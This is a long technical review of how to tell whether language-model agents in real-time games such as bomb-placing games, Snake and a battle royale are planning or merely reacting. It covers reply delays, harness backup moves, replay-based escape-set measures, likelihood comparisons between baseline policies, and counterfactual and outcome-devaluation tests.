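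Both models received the same text descriptions and legal choices. Each model's last action stayed in force until its next reply arrived. The scores below measure progress towards a fixed target in each game, up to 100. The last column shows Jev's results after it received written rules from GPT-6.1-sol.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, running | Jev, paused | Jev, running | Jev, running, with rules |
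|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 | 26.6 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Temple (obstacle course) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 24.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| Bird (flying between pipes) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 16.0 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 24.2 |

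GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six paused games. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 against Jev's 13.51. In Snake, its typical reply took 14 seconds. The snake moved about 21 times in that time, and ate an average of 0.1 pieces of food per game. Someone who saw only the running games would conclude that GPT-6.1-sol could hardly play.

A fast reply is not enough to score well either. The decision model GLiClass answered in 0.4 seconds on average but scored only 4.42. Without extra help, none of the 13 models averaged more than 16.62 in the running games.

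Even a short delay can make a sound decision look like a blunder. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe on the board the model saw. The reply took 824 milliseconds, slightly longer than one step of the game, so the snake moved down before the turn took effect and then hit a deadly decoy. We need to judge the decision by the board when the model saw it, even though the result depends on the board when the action took effect. Pan and colleagues call the time between those two moments the *action age*.

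### Carrying out another model's plan

Pan and colleagues then used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev. The teacher studied games that Jev had played badly, went back to saved positions, and tried other sequences of actions with the game paused or slowed down. It wrote short rules based on what worked. Jev tested the draft rules at full speed, and the teacher revised them. The researchers adopted a new set of rules for a game only if it raised Jev's score on separate tasks. The teacher took no part in the final games.

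After two rounds of teaching, Jev's average score in the six running games rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in every game. One rule for Snake was to check the next turn as well as the immediate move and keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end. A rule for Bird was to flap at once if waiting would leave the bird below the gap in the pipes.

The practice games seem to have been essential. When the teacher wrote rules only from studying Jev's failures, the average after one round was 13.08, slightly below the starting average. When both teacher and student practised, the average was 19.35, although the versions did not get the same amount of practice. The rules also helped models that had played no part in developing them. StartLux 4B, another decision model, improved from 12.22 to 25.05. The larger StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple.

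Like the network that Kartal and colleagues trained to imitate a search program, Jev benefited from planning done before the game began, in its case by another model. Jev may still have looked ahead a little, since the Snake rule involves considering the next turn.

The same thing could happen in a bomb-placing game. Suppose a model's instructions include the rule "if your rival is in a dead end and you are standing at the way out, lay a bomb and leave". The model could then set the trap described in the first section without working out anyone's escape set. It might lose this skill if the rule were deleted or the game reached a position the rule did not cover. A study of a model's strategy should therefore include the full instructions and identify who or what wrote them.

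### Training a model to choose when to think

Developers can train a single model to adjust how long it thinks, instead of pairing a fast model with a slow one. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on Snake and on Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road without being hit. They let the game keep running during training, so that the model was exposed to the consequences of delay. They also added each new board to the model's text while it was still reasoning, so that it did not have to finish reasoning about an old position. They started with slow games and gradually sped them up.

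In Snake, with only 50 tokens per step, a model trained on paused games earned 0.02 of the maximum reward on the kinds of task used in training. Training on running games raised this to 0.55. Adding new boards during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the games raised it to 0.85.

Schneider and colleagues distinguish between failing by action, when the model makes a bad move, and failing by inaction, when the game changes before it moves. They tested three versions of the model on a new Frogger task that required crossing the road and returning, again with 50 tokens per step. The version trained on paused games failed by inaction every time. A version that had to answer within each step's budget never failed by inaction, but made a fatal move in 75.8 per cent of games. The version with all three changes failed by inaction in 19 per cent of games and by action in 11.7 per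 cent, and won the rest. These results come from one small model in two simple games, with tokens as a proxy for time.

The distinction matters when a player in a bomb-placing game dies from its own bomb. It may have laid the bomb where there was no escape, or it may have had an escape route but replied too late to use it. The first mistake suggests that the model failed to look ahead, while the second is compatible with a good plan.

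A model trained in this way may also react on one move and plan on the next. Neither label may fit the agent as a whole, so we have to ask how it chose a particular move.

### Moves that the model did not choose

In Opper AI's *jevman*, six decision models each played 100 games of Pac-Man in real time. At every junction, the harness sends the model the maze and the ghosts' positions, and the model returns a probability for each direction. If the answer takes longer than two seconds, "a simple backup rule" chooses instead. Opper AI counts these backup moves separately and records every game so that others can replay it exactly.

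Without that count, an observer who saw Pac-Man retreat from a ghost might credit the model with a good survival instinct, even though the backup rule had made the move. Behaviour that looks like the model's default policy may come from the backup rule instead.

In a bomb-placing game, the same model could look helpless or prudent depending on which move the harness substitutes when the model answers late. If the harness makes the player stand still, the player dies whenever it is in the path of a blast. If it repeats the last move, the player may walk into the flames. If it uses a rule that moves the player out of threatened cells, the player usually survives.

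Even a small share of late replies can matter, because a model may take longest to reply in the hardest positions. In RealtimeBench, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median reply time of 0.88 seconds in Mario, but one reply in twenty took at least 13.64 seconds. If the slow replies cluster in dangerous positions, a backup rule that makes only one move in twenty could account for much of a player's survival.

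### Separating the model from its clock and its code

To check whether slow replies keep a model from planning, the tester runs it from the same starting boards, once with the game running while it replies and once with the game paused. The instructions, legal actions and opponents should stay the same. If the model sets traps only when the game is paused, it can plan, but not fast enough for live play. If it sets no traps even when the game is paused, slow replies are not the reason. The paused games show what the model can do when it has time, so they should not be used to describe how it plays live.

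The tester removes the harness's list of threats, bomb timers and pathfinding one at a time, and measures how the play changes. The tester can also replace the model with a random choice among legal moves, to see how much the harness achieves by itself. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) reports one such layer-by-layer test over 54 games of a cooperative version of Battleship. The first three layers of the harness accounted for most of the agent's competence, and the agent called the language model only occasionally.

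Changing the harness can affect results more than changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a set of programming tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 68 per cent of the time with one harness and 34 per cent with another. Measuring such effects in games takes many matches. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), researchers tested five versions of an agent over 10 games each. The two versions without a library of written skills won 3 and 4 games, and the three with one won 6 each. The difference was not statistically significant even when the researchers pooled all 50 games. If the true win rates were 35 and 60 per cent, an experiment would need about 60 games with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

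A model that does worse with a stripped harness may still be able to plan. It may have trouble reading a grid laid out as text, and so plan from a wrong picture of the board. Asking it to list the cells each bomb will reach, separately from choosing a move, would help distinguish trouble reading the grid from an inability to plan.

**A log of late and illegal moves.** For every move, the log should contain the board the model received, its full reply, the action the game carried out, and the time of each. It should also record whether the model chose the action or the harness substituted it, because a harness may replace late or illegal moves. *TowerMind* (2026), a test of language models in a tower defence game, reports the share of valid actions alongside the score. With such a log, an analyst can set aside the moves the model did not choose before looking for strategy in the rest.

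## What can a replay show about strategy?

Without the moves that the harness made, a replay is a list of positions and actions. A bomb laid next to an opponent may have been a trap or a harmless explosion in the open, depending on where the opponent could have gone. Replay analysis therefore begins by working out which moves each player could still make at every step.

### Reconstructing the choices

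The log must hold enough to rebuild every board exactly, and the agent's observations alone are not enough. Resnick and colleagues list what a Pommerman agent receives: the board, its position, how many bombs it has left, how far its blasts reach, whether it can kick, and the reach and remaining time of each bomb it can see. The list leaves out who laid each bomb and which way a kicked bomb is sliding. In team games, the agent sees only two cells in each direction. The log therefore needs the full board, the owner and movement of every bomb, every player's action, and what the agent saw. The analyst uses the full board to work out what happened and the agent's view to judge whether its choice was sensible.

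The next step is to compute each player's escape set. One of the agents that Osogami and Takahashi built does a similar calculation during play, and it works equally well afterwards:

1. Run the bombs forward from the recorded board until the last flames have gone out. Let flames set off other bombs and burn wooden walls, and note which cells burn at which step.
2. Starting from the player's cell, list every combination of time and cell that the player could reach by waiting or by moving to a free neighbouring cell, without entering flames.
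3. Work backwards from the last step and strike out every combination from which the player can't survive to the end.
4. Take the cells that remain at the moment of the last explosion. These are the escape set. The number of remaining combinations is the "survivability" described in the first section.

The result depends on the other players, so it helps to run the calculation twice, once with them standing still and once with them spreading into every cell they could reach. If the set is empty only in the second case, the player still had a way out unless other players blocked it.

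Osogami and Takahashi's agent also divides an opponent's count by what the count would be if the agent were not on the board. This separates the agent's effect from the walls' effect. In the corner position from the first section, B could reach safety on b2, b4 or b5 if A were absent. With A on b3, only b2 is left, and A's bomb removes that too.

### Five measures

The analyst can use the escape sets to compute the measures below. The middle column describes an agent that only tries to stay alive.

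| Measure | Under a survival heuristic | Evidence of something more |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs that shrink an opponent's escape set | Few, and only by accident | The agent lays bombs mainly when they leave the opponent no exit, and seldom beside opponents with open routes |
| Deaths by own bomb, per bomb laid | Near zero if the agent checks its own exit, high if it does not | None, since careful dodgers and planners both score low |
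| Kills, compared with opponents' suicides | Almost all opponents' deaths are suicides | The agent's move, not the victim's, removes the last exit |
| Waiting when safe | Long spells, whatever the opponents are doing | The agent stops waiting when an opponent runs short of exits |
| Plans kept over several moves | The agent changes direction with each new threat | The agent passes nearer targets on its way to a cell where it then lays a trapping bomb |

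The first measure needs a comparison, because almost any bomb takes some cells away from someone. SimpleAgent, which bombs any enemy next to it, would score well on a raw count. The analyst should run SimpleAgent on the same recorded positions and see whether the language model's bombs leave opponents fewer exits than SimpleAgent's would have.

One way to tell a kill from a suicide is to find the last step at which the victim's escape set contained at least one cell and check whose action emptied it. This works better than checking whose bomb it was, because an opponent may walk into a dead end beside a bomb that had posed no danger to it. Players move simultaneously, so two actions sometimes empty the set together, and those deaths need their own category. The same test shows whether an agent killed by its own bomb had no way out from the start, or lost it later because a rival blocked the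 exit or the agent's reply came too late.

Persistence is the weakest of the five measures. Pathfinding code can make any agent look purposeful, as it did with Navocado, and a program that replans at every step may keep switching goals.

### Positions where two policies disagree

The analyst can also compare each of the agent's moves with those of two baseline policies, one reactive and one planning. In most positions both would do the same thing, such as leaving a cell that is about to burn. The useful positions are *diagnostic positions*, where the two policies would choose different actions.

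*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents a way to find such positions for pairs of reinforcement-learning agents. One agent plays while the program checks what the other would do in each state. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps to show where its choice leads, and then the game returns to the point of disagreement. Afterwards the two swap roles, because the agent in control determines which states come up. Replays have the same problem, since an agent that keeps away from its opponents seldom reaches a position where it could trap one, and its games therefore provide little evidence of whether it would.

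In an invented example, a reactive and a planning baseline choose the same move in 388 of 400 positions and different moves in the other 12, which are the diagnostic positions. The agent makes the shared move all 388 times. In the diagnostic positions, it makes the planner's move 8 times and the reactive move 4 times. Overall, it agrees with the planner on 396 of 400 moves, or 99 per cent, and with the reactive policy on 392, or 98 per cent. These overall rates don't show whether the agent is planning or reacting, because 388 of the moves fit both baselines equally well.

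To do better, we can ask how probable each policy makes the moves that the agent actually chose. Suppose that each policy makes its preferred move with probability 0.8 and each of the other five actions with probability 0.04, to allow for slips. Where the policies agree, they give the agent's move the same probability, so those positions cancel out. Each time the agent makes the planner's move in a diagnostic position, the odds shift towards the planner by a factor of 0.8/0.04 = 20. Each reactive move shifts them back by the same factor. The result is

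20⁸ / 20⁴ = 20⁴ = 160,000

to 1 in favour of the planner.

### Why 160,000 to 1 is too high

This calculation treats the 12 moves as independent, but moves in a game depend on each other. The eight moves that favour the planner might come from two four-step walks, and the other four from one. If each walk followed from one decision, there are only three decisions to count, two for the planner and one against, and the odds fall to 20 to 1.

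They also depend on the assumed rate of slips. If each policy makes its preferred move only half the time and each of the other actions one time in ten, the factor per position is 5, and the total is 625 to 1.

The assumed slips don't match the data either. A planner that slipped on a fifth of its moves would have made a different move in about 78 of the 388 shared positions, but the agent never did. It departed from the planner only where the reactive policy recommended something else, and random slips would not be so selective. A third policy may therefore fit better than both, such as planning when an opponent is within three cells and reacting otherwise. If that rule predicts all 12 moves, the data favour it over the planner by another 160,000 to 1. But anyone who has seen the 12 moves can invent a rule to match them, so the rule has to predict moves in new games before it counts as supported.

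Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) show in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that a third policy can easily be mistaken for planning. They simulated learning programs on the two-step task, which psychologists use to tell planning from habit. In a simplified version, the player chooses A or B. A usually leads to place *a* and B to place *b*, but one time in five each leads to the other place. One place gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these rates swap from time to time.

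Suppose the player chooses A, lands in *b* by an unlikely turn, and gets a reward. A program that repeats whatever earned a reward will choose A again. A planner will choose B, because B usually leads to *b*. But a program can also choose B without planning. Akam and colleagues built one that learned only a table of responses, such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B". It had no model of where each choice leads, yet the standard analyses classed it as a planner. Reward rates would not have distinguished the planner from the program that repeats rewarded choices in the original version of the task, where they earned rewards on 55.7 and 55.8 per cent of trials respectively.

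In a bomb-placing game, the last section's rule for bombing a rival in a dead end could also match a planner in most positions where a rival can be trapped, so the analyst should include it as a third baseline.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on the moves of real language models, though in a board game without bombs. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, models played four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 by 9 board and try to make a line of four. The researchers collected 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to extract the moves that each trace considered. They tested which of several formulas best predicted the move the model chose. A short-sighted formula scored each candidate by the board immediately after the move. A far-sighted one followed all the replies and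 counter-replies in the trace, assuming that each side would pick its best option. Both turned the scores into probabilities, so a choice between two nearly equal moves was weak evidence for either formula, which is more realistic than using a fixed probability of 0.8.

The short-sighted formula predicted better than the far-sighted one for every language model in the comparison, whereas earlier research on human players of the same game found the opposite. On turns where only one formula was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the far-sighted one 512 times. With this many turns, dependence between moves is less of a worry than it is with 12. But the 512 turns are too many to dismiss as slips, and some other formula might account for them.

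### Counting errors that no strategy would explain

The comparison above is only as reliable as its baseline policies. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (April 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues avoid choosing baselines by counting moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, using only the agent's actions.

Their agents walk around a grid map looking for tasks, some of which they can complete only after others. An agent sees only which directions are open from its cell and whether the cell contains a task. The tasks have random four-character names, so the agent can't guess their order. It has to complete a final task within a limited number of steps.

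At each step, the method lists the sensible destinations. If the final task is ready to complete, its cell is the only destination. Otherwise, the list contains every known cell the agent has not visited and every task that is ready. A move that brings the agent no closer to any of these is an error. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces between two destinations, since each step takes it closer to one of them. The method therefore also tracks the agent's path since it last made progress, counting closed loops and every use of a cell or passage after the second. A move that raises this count is also an error. An agent can look down a side passage and come back once without penalty, but a second trip counts as an error.

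The move counts as an exploration error if the agent needed to search at that point, and as an exploitation error if it needed to use what it already knew. If either would have been reasonable, the move counts as both.

Park and colleagues tested 13 language models. Differences in exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success rate, compared with 0.6 per cent for exploitation error. This partly reflects the design, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. Actions alone can reveal differences in style that don't show up in the success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of an episode, Gemini kept looking into new cells on its way to the goal, while Claude stuck to cells it knew, even where a route through new ones was just as short.

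Such a style may depend on the prompt and the harness as well as the model. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63 to 80 per cent, while a sentence telling it to prioritise exploitation lowered the rate to 50 per cent. In another test, the harness added a summary of the cells visited and the tasks that were ready. The model had already seen everything in the summary, but its success rate still rose to 92.6 per cent.

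A low error count is not evidence of planning. An agent following a one-line rule, such as always walking to the nearest unvisited cell, would make no exploration errors. Park and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of behaviour, because an agent's path affects how many chances it has to make each kind of error.

A similar count of errors would work in a bomb-placing game. One clear error is to lay a bomb that leaves the agent no way to escape when other moves would have kept it alive. There are exceptions, such as the tie-break in Hypersonic that rewards an agent for blowing itself up along with its last opponent. The count would identify incompetent agents, but it would not distinguish an agent that dodges bombs perfectly from one that traps opponents perfectly.

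### Thirty games and eleven characters

In June 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to language models from many developers, published a popular example of replay analysis called *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026). Liang, who works for OpenRouter, ran 30 games of a battle royale with 11 models. In a battle royale, everyone fights until one player is left, and a shrinking safe zone forces the players together. These players had guns, grenades and cars. The post ends with plans for a product that would pick the best model for each customer's task, so the company has an interest in showing that the usual rankings are misleading.

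| Model | Wins | Kills | Deaths to the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 30 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 22 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 26 | 7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 2 | 38 | 13 |

These are the four models with the most kills. The other seven won six games between them, and one game was a draw. Liang explains the results by the models' characters, describing Grok as a ruthless hunter that learned to ram opponents with cars and Claude Sonnet as a friendly soul that kept proposing truces. Liang attributes the difference to training, and suggests that Sonnet's training to be careful and helpful made it worse at the game, an effect Liang calls an "alignment tax".

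Thirty games are enough to show that Grok was better than average in this set-up. If all 11 models were equally good, the chance of any of them winning 13 or more games would be below 1 in 100,000. Grok's true win rate is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 61 per cent.

The other ten models won 16 games between them, which is too few to rank them. If all ten were equally good, at least one would still reach five wins about one time in six, and on average nearly two would win nothing. GPT 5.4's lead in kills over Grok is also weak evidence, because two equally deadly players would end up at least eight kills apart about four times in ten. The post's table puts Grok second in kills, although Liang writes that it would fall to the middle of the ranking if only kills counted.

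Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat the games as independent. Each model could edit two files between games, one for notes and one describing its persona. Grok wrote the car trick into its persona file, so a lucky discovery in an early game could have influenced all the later ones. In that respect, the 30 games are one long trial, and a second series might have produced a different winner with a different favourite tactic.

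The stories about character hold up less well against the numbers. Liang reports only 10 kills by car across all 30 games, so at least 20 of Grok's 30 kills came some other way. Liang also cites Sonnet's eight deaths to the zone and seven games without a kill as evidence that friendliness held it back. But Grok died to the zone 15 times, and Sonnet came fourth in kills and second in wins. The figure of seven can't be right either, because Sonnet had 22 kills in 30 games and so must have had at least eight games without one. Kimi K2.6, which had eight kills in total, must have had at least 22 such games.

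The replays are good evidence that Sonnet proposed truces. They don't show that the proposals made it lose games, or that training to be helpful led it to make them. One could test the first claim by running the same model with its messages switched off. Testing the second would require versions of one model that differ only in that training.

### Choosing clips, and choosing measures first

Liang's post also presents nine "moments worth watching", including a triple kill by car and a fight over one car that changed hands nine times. Liang calls them "the part I kept showing people". They are real events, but they are a poor guide to how a model usually plays, because Liang picked them as striking moments from 30 games with up to 11 players acting each turn.

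Selected clips from a bomb-placing game could make almost any player look like a strategist. Suppose, as another invented example, that a simple rule-based player lays 20 bombs per game, and that one bomb in 50 happens to leave an opponent with no way out. Over 30 games, the player would set 12 such traps by accident, which is more than enough for a highlights video.

Clips can mislead even when an algorithm chooses them. Amitai and Amir showed 74 people clips of reinforcement-learning agents playing Frogger and asked which of two agents was better. Participants who saw five clips per agent, which an algorithm picked because the agent's choice mattered most at those points, struggled to tell. One called the best agent "very indecisive" and wrote that an agent with less than half its average score "seems to have a plan". Amitai and Amir suspect that a single clip, in which the better agent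 hopped between logs, gave this impression. Participants who instead saw both agents continue from the same position after disagreeing did significantly better in all three comparisons. They were no more confident, however, so a viewer's confidence is little guide to whether they have read a clip correctly.

A handful of matches can mislead in the same way. At the 2018 Pommerman competition, the program Eisenach beat one of Osogami and Takahashi's two teams four games to one. In 1,000 later matches, their team won 492 and Eisenach won 403. The later matches ran on different computers, and their team had sometimes run out of time at the competition, so chance may not fully explain the reversal. Still, someone who watched only the five competition games could easily have attributed Eisenach's win to better strategy.

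Before watching the replays, the analyst should write down the measures, the baseline policies, the assumed rate of slips, the number of games, and how to count several moves that belong to one walk. A few practice games can help settle these choices, but they should not count towards the result. Anyone who judges the clips should not know which model is playing. A random draw from the diagnostic positions is fairer than a hand-picked selection, because it includes positions in which the agent made the reactive move.

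The whole analysis is also worth testing on players whose methods are known, such as SimpleAgent and a tree-search program, each of which can play as many games as the language model will. If the analysis classifies SimpleAgent as a planner, the analyst needs to fix the analysis before drawing any conclusion about the language model.

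## Does play change when the facts a planner needs are changed?

An agent's replays may contain few diagnostic positions, so a tester can build them. In a *counterfactual check*, the tester changes only one fact in a game state and sees whether the agent's action changes. If the fact matters only because of what would happen several steps later, there is no reason to expect a reactive policy to respond to it.

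*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a dispute in psychology that this kind of test settled. Animals that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that they had learned that their actions made no difference. The rival theory was that passivity is the default response, and that animals learn to suppress it when they can end the shocks. For decades, both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Then Amat and colleagues silenced the brain region thought to suppress passivity while rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the default theory predicted. Someone testing a model in a game likewise has to find a change that a reflexive player and a planning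 player would respond to differently.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same board can produce different moves. The tester runs each version many times, always in a new conversation, and compares how often the agent lays a bomb in each version.

### Five changes to a bomb-placing game

| Test | What the tester changes | Reactive policy | Planning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
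| Exit | Whether the opponent has a way out, while the agent's own danger stays the same | Bombs about equally often either way | Bombs mainly when the exit is sealed |
| Distance | Whether the exit is two, four or eight steps from the opponent | Ignores the exit, or notices it only nearby | Takes the exit into account as far ahead as it looks |
| Scoring | Whether survival still earns anything | Keeps dodging | Gives up its life where that gains points |
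| Opponent | Whether the opponent ever lays bombs | Makes the same move on the same board | Stops waiting for the opponent to blow itself up |
| Rotation | Which way round the board is, or what its objects are called | Makes the same move, rotated to match | Makes the same move, rotated to match |

The rotation test is a control. It shows whether the agent is responding to something that should not matter to either kind of policy, but it does not separate the two.

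### Sealing the exit, then moving it

The drawing shows part of a board. A is the agent, B is its opponent, and x, y and z are walls that the tester can open. Blasts from new bombs reach eight cells, and neither player can kick bombs.

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10 11
a    .  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
b    .  A  B  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
c    #  #  #  x  #  y  #  #  #  z  #
d    #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
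```

If A lays a bomb on b2, the flames will fill row b from b1 to b10. A can shelter on a1, two moves away. B cannot get past the bomb, so if x, y and z are all walls, B's escape set is empty and the bomb is a trap. If x is open, B can reach it in two moves and survive, while A's own danger stays the same.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester builds 50 sealed positions of this kind and 50 open ones. The agent lays a bomb in 30 of the sealed positions and 12 of the open ones, or 60 against 24 per cent. If the positions are independent, the standard error of the 36-point difference is

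√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) ≈ 0.092

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 18 to 54 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the 50 positions of each kind might be ten layouts that the agent played five times each. If the correlation between its choices on the same layout were 0.5, the variance would triple and the interval would run from about 5 to 67 points. New layouts therefore add more information than extra runs on old ones.

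SimpleAgent bombs any enemy next to it, so it would have laid a bomb in all 100 positions. The agent is evidently more selective, but it could still be reacting according to a more specific rule, such as "bomb anyone in a dead end". An agent that followed this rule with occasional mistakes would produce the same difference without calculating where B could be when the bomb goes off.

In the distance test, the tester opens y, four steps from B, or z, eight steps away, instead of x. A new bomb takes ten steps to explode, so B can reach any of these exits in time, and a planner that looks far enough ahead should not bomb B on any of the three boards. A rule that only checks the cells near B will miss z and bomb B. If the agent's 36-point difference disappears when the exit is at z, it either uses such a rule or plans only a few steps ahead.

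A rule that follows the corridor to its end would still pass. To catch that rule, the tester can change how much time B has. Suppose an old bomb replaces the wall on c2, with a one-cell blast and four steps left. Its flames will reach b2 and set off A's new bomb early. A can still lay the bomb and reach a1 in three steps. B can still reach x, but not z. Four policies would then behave as follows:

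| Policy | x open | z open | x open, old bomb | z open, old bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb any neighbour | Bomb | Bomb | Bomb | Bomb |
| Bomb if there is no exit near B | Spare | Bomb | Spare | Bomb |
| Bomb if the corridor has no exit | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |
| Bomb if B cannot escape in time | Spare | Spare | Spare | Bomb |

Only the policy in the bottom row treats the boards with z open differently once the old bomb is there. The old bomb also threatens A, but equally so when x is open, so a change that appears only with z open must have to do with B. An agent that kept to this pattern on many unfamiliar layouts would have to be comparing B's distance from safety with the time left, which is the escape-set calculation. A list of memorised positions could hardly supply that calculation for boards the agent has never seen. If the results are less clear-cut, we can compare the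 four policies by likelihood, as in the last section.

A planner also needs to know how much time is left in the game. If the game will end in eight steps, a new ten-step bomb can't kill anyone, so a planner should have no reason to lay it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar test in a game about sharing money. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a common pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. The largest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. A planner might do the same, because generosity can only benefit the giver if there are later rounds in which others may return it. But when Teo told the model that a round was the last, it still contributed its usual amount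 at all but one of the randomness settings, so it was responding to the kind of game and not to its own position within it. These were fairly small models, and Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable ones did stop cooperating in the last round.

### A plausible number of bombs

The agent in the invented example laid 42 bombs in 100 positions. An agent that ignored the board and laid a bomb 42 per cent of the time would lay about the same total, but roughly 21 on each kind of board. Anyone who only counted bombs would find the two agents equally aggressive.

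In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in October with Rock-Paper-Scissors. They gave language models a record of games between two programs. Some programs chose moves at random with fixed frequencies, such as Rock half the time. Others followed a rule, such as copying the opponent's last move. The models had to work out what each program was doing and continue the game for 1,000 rounds.

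In 282 cases, a model got a program's strategy wrong, but the frequencies of Rock, Paper and Scissors were often close to correct. Changing 2 per cent of the moves would have corrected the frequencies in 41.8 per cent of these cases, and changing 10 per cent would have corrected them in 62.1 per cent.

The researchers also had each model predict one move at a time, showing it the true history before each prediction so that its earlier mistakes could not mislead it. DeepSeek Reasoner then predicted 93.3 per cent of moves correctly and GPT-5 82.5 per cent, but GPT-5-mini predicted only 54.2 per cent and DeepSeek Chat 52.5 per cent. The records contained enough information to identify every player, since a simple statistical program did so by comparing how well each candidate strategy fitted them. In a second task, the models continued sequences of letters in which each letter depended on up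 to eight earlier ones. Most did much worse when each letter depended on eight, even when the instructions stated the rule.

These experiments test how well models imitate other players, so they do not directly measure planning, but they show why a test of strategy has to look at what the agent does in each kind of position. They also suggest that a model may be able to follow a rule for one move but stop following it over a long game, so a tester should check single decisions before drawing conclusions from whole matches.

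### When survival no longer pays

The scoring test comes from research on rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the earned food by pairing it with illness, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, but got no food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

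These rats had never pressed the lever and received food they disliked, so they could not have learned from experience that pressing now had a bad result. The natural explanation is that they combined their knowledge of what the lever produced with how much they now valued that food. If they had pressed only out of habit, they would have kept pressing as before. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Psychologists call this method *outcome devaluation*.

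It matters that no food came out during the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a more recent experiment, rats with an aversion to the food pressed the lever as much as the others while it produced nothing, but pressed less when the food returned. If the researchers had tested only with food, they could have mistaken the effect of an unpleasant result for foresight. Similarly, a tester who changes the scoring of a game should not show the agent its score until the test is over, or the agent may learn from the new rewards.

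Dickinson argued in 1985 that the same activity can be either an action guided by its outcome or a habit, depending on the training. He thought it became a habit because, after long training, the animal no longer noticed any connection between how much it pressed a lever and how much food it got, not because of the amount of practice as such. Dodging in a bomb-placing game could have become a habit in a similar way. A model may have learned to leave threatened cells because survival usually helps, and may go on leaving them when it does not.

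One test puts the agent in a position where it can lay a bomb that would kill both itself and its opponent. Under the usual rules, it should look for a better move. The tester then announces that a kill earns one point, survival earns nothing, and the game ends with the next explosion. A planner should now lay the bomb, while an agent with a default survival heuristic will still run away. The game has to end there because otherwise surviving could still help the agent score later.

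Unlike a rat, which has to eat the food to find out that it has changed, a language model can be told about a change in the score, but this introduces another difficulty. Schulz and Scheuber warn that a model's response may be an extrapolation from its training text, or the behaviour of a character it has learned from that text. A model told that its life is worth nothing might play the part of a reckless fighter without working out what recklessness would gain. The tester can check for this by adding positions in which a bomb would kill only the agent, while another move would still score. A planner makes the other move, but an agent playing the reckless fighter may well lay the bomb.

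New instructions might also disrupt an agent's play in general. Experiments on rats address a similar problem by devaluing different rewards for different animals. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, half the rats acquired an aversion to food pellets and the other half to a sugar solution. In a game, the tester could remove the points for survival in half the runs and the points for power-ups in the other half. A planner should pursue only the goal that no longer earns points less often.

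### The same board with a different past

The opponent test changes what the agent knows about its rival. In the second section's example, with a draw worth half a win, waiting for the rival to blow itself up was worth 0.8 and attacking was worth 0.75. If the rival never lays bombs, waiting is worth only 0.5, the value of a draw. A planner should then attack, if an attack is as likely to succeed as before.

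To make this comparison, the tester should show the agent the same board twice and change only the information about the rival. Whole games are a poor substitute, because even an agent that only dodges will look bolder when it has no enemy bombs to avoid. Stating the information outright is safer than leaving the agent to infer it from a long log. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors study, GPT-5-mini identified 58 per cent of the rule-following players from 100 rounds of play, but only 40 per cent from 1,000.

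An extra sentence can affect a model's move even if a planner would have no use for it. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, April 2026) measured this using Ludo, a race game in which players roll a die, move one of four pieces, and send an opponent's piece back to its base by landing on it. Its 480 positions were isolated, so one decision could not affect the next, and each posed a single choice, such as whether to capture a piece or move to a safe square.

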